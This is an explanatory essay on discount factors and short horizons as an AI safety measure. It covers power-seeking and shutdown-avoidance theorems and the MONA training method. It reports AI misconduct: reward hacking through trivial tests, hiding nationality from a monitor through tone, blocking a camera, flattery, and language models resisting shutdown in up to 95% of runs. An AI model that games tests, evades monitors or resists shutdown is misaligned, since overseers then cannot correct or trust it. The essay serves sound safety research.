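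For a language model, the effect of γ depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent needs 50 actions to finish a task and writes 400 tokens, or fragments of words, for each one. Seen from the start, a reward at the end of the task keeps 99.5% of its weight if γ is 0.9999 per action, but only 13.5% if γ is 0.9999 per token. Two training runs can have the same γ and very different horizons, so reporting a half-life in tokens or actions is more informative than reporting γ alone.

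Discounting per token also puts a price on long reasoning. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. It can write 2,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or write 20,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time:

| γ per token | Value of the short answer | Value of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training favours the long answer at γ = 1 and γ = 0.99999, but the short one at γ = 0.9999. The switch happens at about γ = 0.99998, where the half-life is roughly 31,000 tokens.

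Developers can use this to discourage unnecessary reasoning, since any γ below 1 favours the shorter answer when both are right equally often. But the discount applies equally to padding and to reasoning that the model needs, so a factor that trims easy answers may also make the model give up on hard problems. That is a mistake if the developer would not accept a 30-point fall in accuracy to save 18,000 tokens. Subtracting a penalty per token from the reward would make this trade-off easier to see. If the penalty is one hundred-thousandth of a reward, the extra 18,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.18, and the long answer is still worth choosing.

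### Average reward

A designer whose true aim involves no discounting could tell the agent to maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. Skalse and Abate point out that averaging is an alternative to discounting rather than a form of it. The two coincide when every run has the same length, because maximising the average is then the same as giving every reward equal weight.

An average-reward agent would reject the program that works for 100 steps and then earns nothing, even with a tolerance of 0.001 per step. The program's long-run average reward is 0, compared with 1 for a program that keeps working, and the difference would be the same if the failure came after a million steps.

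The drawback of maximizing long-run average reward is that the agent ignores what happens over any finite stretch of time. A program that earns nothing for a million steps and then full reward forever has an average of 1, so even a perfect optimizer might install it. The designer could add a second rule that breaks ties in favour of earlier rewards. Even then, an agent with a tolerance could accept an arbitrarily long delay for a slightly better average. If it gains 0.002 per step after a million lost steps, it needs another 500 million steps to make up the loss.

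Maximizing average reward also leaves the agent fully exposed to errors in its beliefs. The agent in the earlier example thinks a machine is equally fragile under careful and rough handling, when only rough handling breaks it, with a 2% chance per step. Because the agent expects the machine to break eventually either way, it expects an average reward of 0 from both and has no reason to prefer careful handling. It may lose 100% of the reward it could have earned, compared with 15% at γ = 0.9.

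### Fixed finite horizons

A designer can instead give the agent a fixed lifetime, which removes the need to choose γ but requires choosing when rewards stop counting. If the agent handles the machine roughly, it loses 9% of the available reward over 10 steps, 57% over 100 and 95% over 1,000. Like a smaller γ, a shorter horizon limits the harm from wrong beliefs but makes the agent neglect later rewards.

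The agent also needs to know how much time is left. With one step to go, it should take any available reward, but with 1,000 to go it may do better to repair the machine. Its best policy can therefore differ at every step, even in an environment that never changes. Exponential discounting avoids this because an agent with a constant γ always faces the same problem in the same state.

In some problems, planning over a finite period leads to decisions as good as planning with no end date. *How long is long enough?* (2024) studies how to schedule energy storage when prices change over time. The operator might plan 36 hours ahead, carry out only the first 24 hours and then plan again. In the paper, a planning period is a forecast horizon if the decisions for those first 24 hours would also be optimal with no end date, whatever prices are after the plan ends. Any longer planning period is then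 also a forecast horizon.

If electricity is so cheap at hour 30 that every good plan leaves the battery full then, prices after hour 30 can't affect what the operator should do before it, so the operator has no reason to look further ahead. If the battery took weeks to fill, one cheap hour wouldn't be enough to fill it, and the operator would need a longer plan because later prices could affect earlier decisions.

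The test applies to a particular forecast, so an operator has to repeat it as prices change. It also relies on the forecast being correct up to the end of the plan. An agent with an open-ended task will find the test harder to pass, because the agent would have to show that nothing after its horizon could change what it should do now. It can't show this when it faces an irreversible choice whose benefits arrive after the horizon.

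## Short horizons as a safety measure

Designers might make an agent impatient on purpose, because many of the plans people fear from a powerful AI would take a long time to pay off. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step from its ordinary work. It could instead stop working for 50 steps, gather money, computers and influence, and then earn the full reward of 1 at every step for ever. The two options are worth:

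ordinary work = 0.1/(1−γ)

build-up = γ⁵⁰/(1−γ)

The agent switches from ordinary work to gathering resources when its discount factor γ rises above about 0.955, the point where γ⁵⁰ = 0.1. At γ = 0.9, it values ordinary work at 1 and gathering resources at 0.05, so it keeps working. At γ = 0.99, the values are 10 and 60.5, so it starts gathering resources.

A build-up that multiplies the agent's reward by R is attractive only if it takes fewer than log₂ R half-lives. A tenfold gain, for example, justifies a wait of at most about 3.3 half-lives. In an online discussion of this idea, one participant considered an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and could turn the whole Earth into them. Taking over the world might then be worth 10³⁰ (about 2¹⁰⁰) times as much as ordinary work, so the AI would reject any takeover that needed more than about 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one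 second, that limit is about 100 seconds. The proposal was to test prototypes with very short half-lives, then lengthen them as confidence grew.

The estimate depends on a limit to the agent's possible gain. Another participant objected that a tiny chance of a far larger payoff, such as sending resources back in time, could outweigh any discount. Capping the reward solves this problem. If no reward can exceed 1, an agent that already earns 0.1 can gain at most tenfold, and a delay of 3.3 half-lives is enough to deter it.

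Lengthening the half-life gradually may give testers little warning. The agent in the example works normally at γ = 0.954 and abandons its work at γ = 0.956. Testers would see nothing unusual until they crossed a threshold whose position they didn't know.

### Patience and power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied whether most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Their theorems cover optimal agents that can fully observe an environment with finitely many states. To define "most", they take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the other.

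Suppose an agent can shut down immediately or walk down a 50-step corridor and enter one of nine rooms. It stays forever in the final state it chooses, and every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent maximises its average reward, only the final state matters. The "off" state is the best of the ten final states 10% of the time, so the agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time. At γ = 0 it compares only the "off" state with the first step of the corridor, so it shuts down half the time. At γ = 0.9 the result is almost the same, because the rooms' rewards get only 0.5% of the total weight.

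But if the nine rooms were one step away, as the "off" state is, the agent would avoid shutdown 90% of the time at every γ. A lower γ weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown only when the extra options are further away than the "off" state.

The theorems reflect this difference. One result compares two actions and holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. It requires the options after one action to include a step-for-step copy of all the options after the other, plus at least one more option worth choosing. Turner and colleagues say this condition is hard to satisfy. Their result on avoiding shutdown applies to many more environments because it compares only where the agent can end up, but it assumes that the agent maximises average reward. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to seek power when the discount factor is near 1.

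They define power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward per step the agent could get from its position. They do prove that power itself changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1.

A lower γ can also change which kind of power is worth having. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return for a step after each visit. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power is about 0.67 when γ is near 0, the same as if it could stay in the neighbouring state. When γ is near 1, its power is 0.58, because it can spend only half its time in that state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* suggests that short-sighted agents may tend to accumulate short-term power, and far-sighted ones long-term power.

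*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in situations they never met in training. Suppose an agent can switch off and receive a reward of 1 per step, or spend 20 steps without reward to reach a place that pays 0.5 per step. It switches off. If we swap the two rewards, the agent avoids shutdown when γ²⁰ is above 0.5, which means the discount factor γ is above 0.966. The theorem shows that, for a high enough γ, such a swap always makes the agent avoid shutdown, as long as it can keep returning to the other place. If an agent is equally likely to learn the original or the swapped rewards, and there are many such places, it will probably avoid shutdown.

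Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one just because the situation is new, and he argues that current AI systems generalise from experience similarly. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that an agent will generalise correctly when asked to shut down.

### What a patient agent pays to stay on

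Turner and colleagues count how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but they do not measure how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button.

For example, an agent that tries to discover facts might be able to find 101 at the next step if it is still running. If it values being shut down the same as finding nothing, it will give up as many as 101γ facts now to stay on, which is about 10 facts at γ = 0.1 and about 91 at γ = 0.9. An agent that would rather be off will similarly give up facts to have the shutdown button pressed.

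The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that its preferences are consistent. It also shows that impatience has a drawback, because the agent is useful on long tasks only if it is willing to give up facts now for facts later. Designers could accept some patience if they could make interfering with the button require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. But if interfering requires no sacrifice, any γ above 0 gives this agent a reason to interfere.

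Thorstad argues that such results leave out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent might treat a request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous, or might care about respecting the person who made it. Both of these responses require additional assumptions about the agent's beliefs and goals, as does ignoring the request.

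Training can also reduce an agent's motive for avoiding shutdown without making the agent impatient. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, trained agents in small grids to choose well among histories of the same length but have no preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent can make long-term investments within whatever lifetime it gets, but has no reason to extend that lifetime.

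This method has its own drawback, because the agent often passes up larger rewards. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it five steps to collect ten coins. An agent with no preference about how long it runs presses the button half the time and averages 5.5 coins. If the longer run offered 1,000 coins, it would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad considers this loss a reason to establish how serious shutdown resistance is before adopting such methods.

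### Training on single steps with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the agent's training short-sighted and relies on an overseer for foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if the rewards that follow it are high. MONA ignores later rewards (γ = 0) and encourages an action based only on its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how much it will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

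An overseer could approve 50 steps spent building a vaccine factory and reject 50 steps spent gathering influence, whereas a low discount factor alone would discourage both.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses a series of actions to earn high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

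In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting less realistic.

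In the second environment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten versions. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and was about as high as a model could get without using nationality.

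The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into the hole, but the run ended if a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. An agent trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but the researchers still found horizons at which it performed well without cheating.

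This is good evidence that the method works in simple cases, but the language-model tasks had only two steps. Another experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

The overseer's approval also has to be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a second, fixed model made after reading the summary. The first model learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the results.

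The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on perfect approval would be optimal, and that one trained on an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do from each point performs at least as well as that expert. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor. The overseer could also reintroduce a mistaken discount rate by caring too little about distant consequences.

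Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. A longer horizon usually improves performance and gives the agent more opportunities to cheat, but neither effect is guaranteed. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Harm that pays off quickly

A short horizon doesn't discourage harm that brings an immediate reward. In the programming task, a model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also can't stop a chatbot from flattering users if each flattering reply earns a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues think such cheating is easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps, as long as developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

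Resisting shutdown can also have an immediate payoff. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a list of maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, although they stood to gain only the remaining problems. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models tested. The results can be explained without long-term ambition, and unclear instructions may account for much of the resistance.

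An agent can also gain power gradually, through steps that each bring a benefit soon. If resources grow by 5% per step, an agent will wait another step before using them when γ is above 0.952, because 1.05γ is then above 1. At γ = 0.9, the growth would have to exceed 11% per step. A program that doubled its number of copies every five steps would grow by 15% per step, so even this agent would wait. If the same action brings both reward and power, as when a profitable service pays for more computers, the agent doesn't have to wait and will choose that action even at γ = 0.

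Finally, an impatient agent has no reason to reject a long-term plan if it can start the plan without giving up any reward. At γ = 0.9 the 50-step build-up is worth only 0.05, but a perfect optimizer would still begin it if it could do so without interrupting its work.

### Whether the impatience lasts

Training an agent with a low γ doesn't guarantee that it will care little about the future. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't determine what the agent will want. They cite Richard Ngo, who warned in 2020 that a model given short-sighted training may learn to pursue aims of its own. A language model trained to predict one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph, so short-term training can produce longer-term behaviour.

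If every training task ends within ten steps, an agent with long-term goals may behave exactly like one that heavily discounts the future, so testing may not reveal the difference. The two would behave differently only when the first had an opportunity to gain something later.

An agent that really is impatient has little reason to stay that way, because it would give up almost nothing now to prevent a distant change to its goals. Operators can therefore correct it more easily, but other people can also corrupt it more easily. If the agent makes small errors, it might even install a patient successor that behaves the same for the first 100 steps. Designers would have to protect the discount factor themselves instead of relying on the agent to preserve it.

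Developers might also choose to remove the short horizon. A company whose agent refuses profitable long-term projects could lose business to competitors with more patient agents, so it would have a commercial reason to raise γ before anyone had shown that doing so was safe.

### Less ambition, more neglect

A low γ discounts distant disasters as much as distant gains. An impatient agent therefore has less incentive to seize power over a long period, but also less incentive to avoid causing harm that appears late.

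This can make it less willing to accept a justified shutdown. Suppose an agent runs a factory that earns 1 per step, and it values production no matter who is in charge. Its operators warn that there is a 50% chance of an accident after 100 steps that would end production for ever. They ask the agent to shut down so that they can run the factory safely at 0.9 per step. If the agent believes them, the options are worth:

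shutting down = 0.9/(1−γ)

continuing = (1 − 0.5γ¹⁰⁰)/(1−γ)

The agent accepts shutdown only if γ is above about 0.984. At γ = 0.9 it fully believes the warning but continues, because the accident lowers the value of continuing by only 0.00013. Thorstad argues that a request can persuade an agent by informing it of danger. This argument therefore works less well for an impatient agent when the danger is distant.

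If the same agent also had the opportunity to gather resources for 50 steps, its choices would be:

| Agent's γ | Gathers resources for 50 steps? | Accepts shutdown to avoid the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.955 | No | No |
| 0.955 to 0.984 | Yes | No |
| Above 0.984 | Yes | Yes |

No discount factor makes the agent both leave the resources alone and accept the shutdown. If the accident would happen after 10 steps instead of 100, any γ between about 0.851 and 0.955 would make the agent do both. Deliberate impatience is therefore most promising for tasks where the agent's mistakes show up quickly and any dangerous build-up would take much longer. It is a poor safeguard for an agent that manages something with slow consequences, such as a power grid or a research programme, unless someone else monitors the long-term effects and can overrule the agent.
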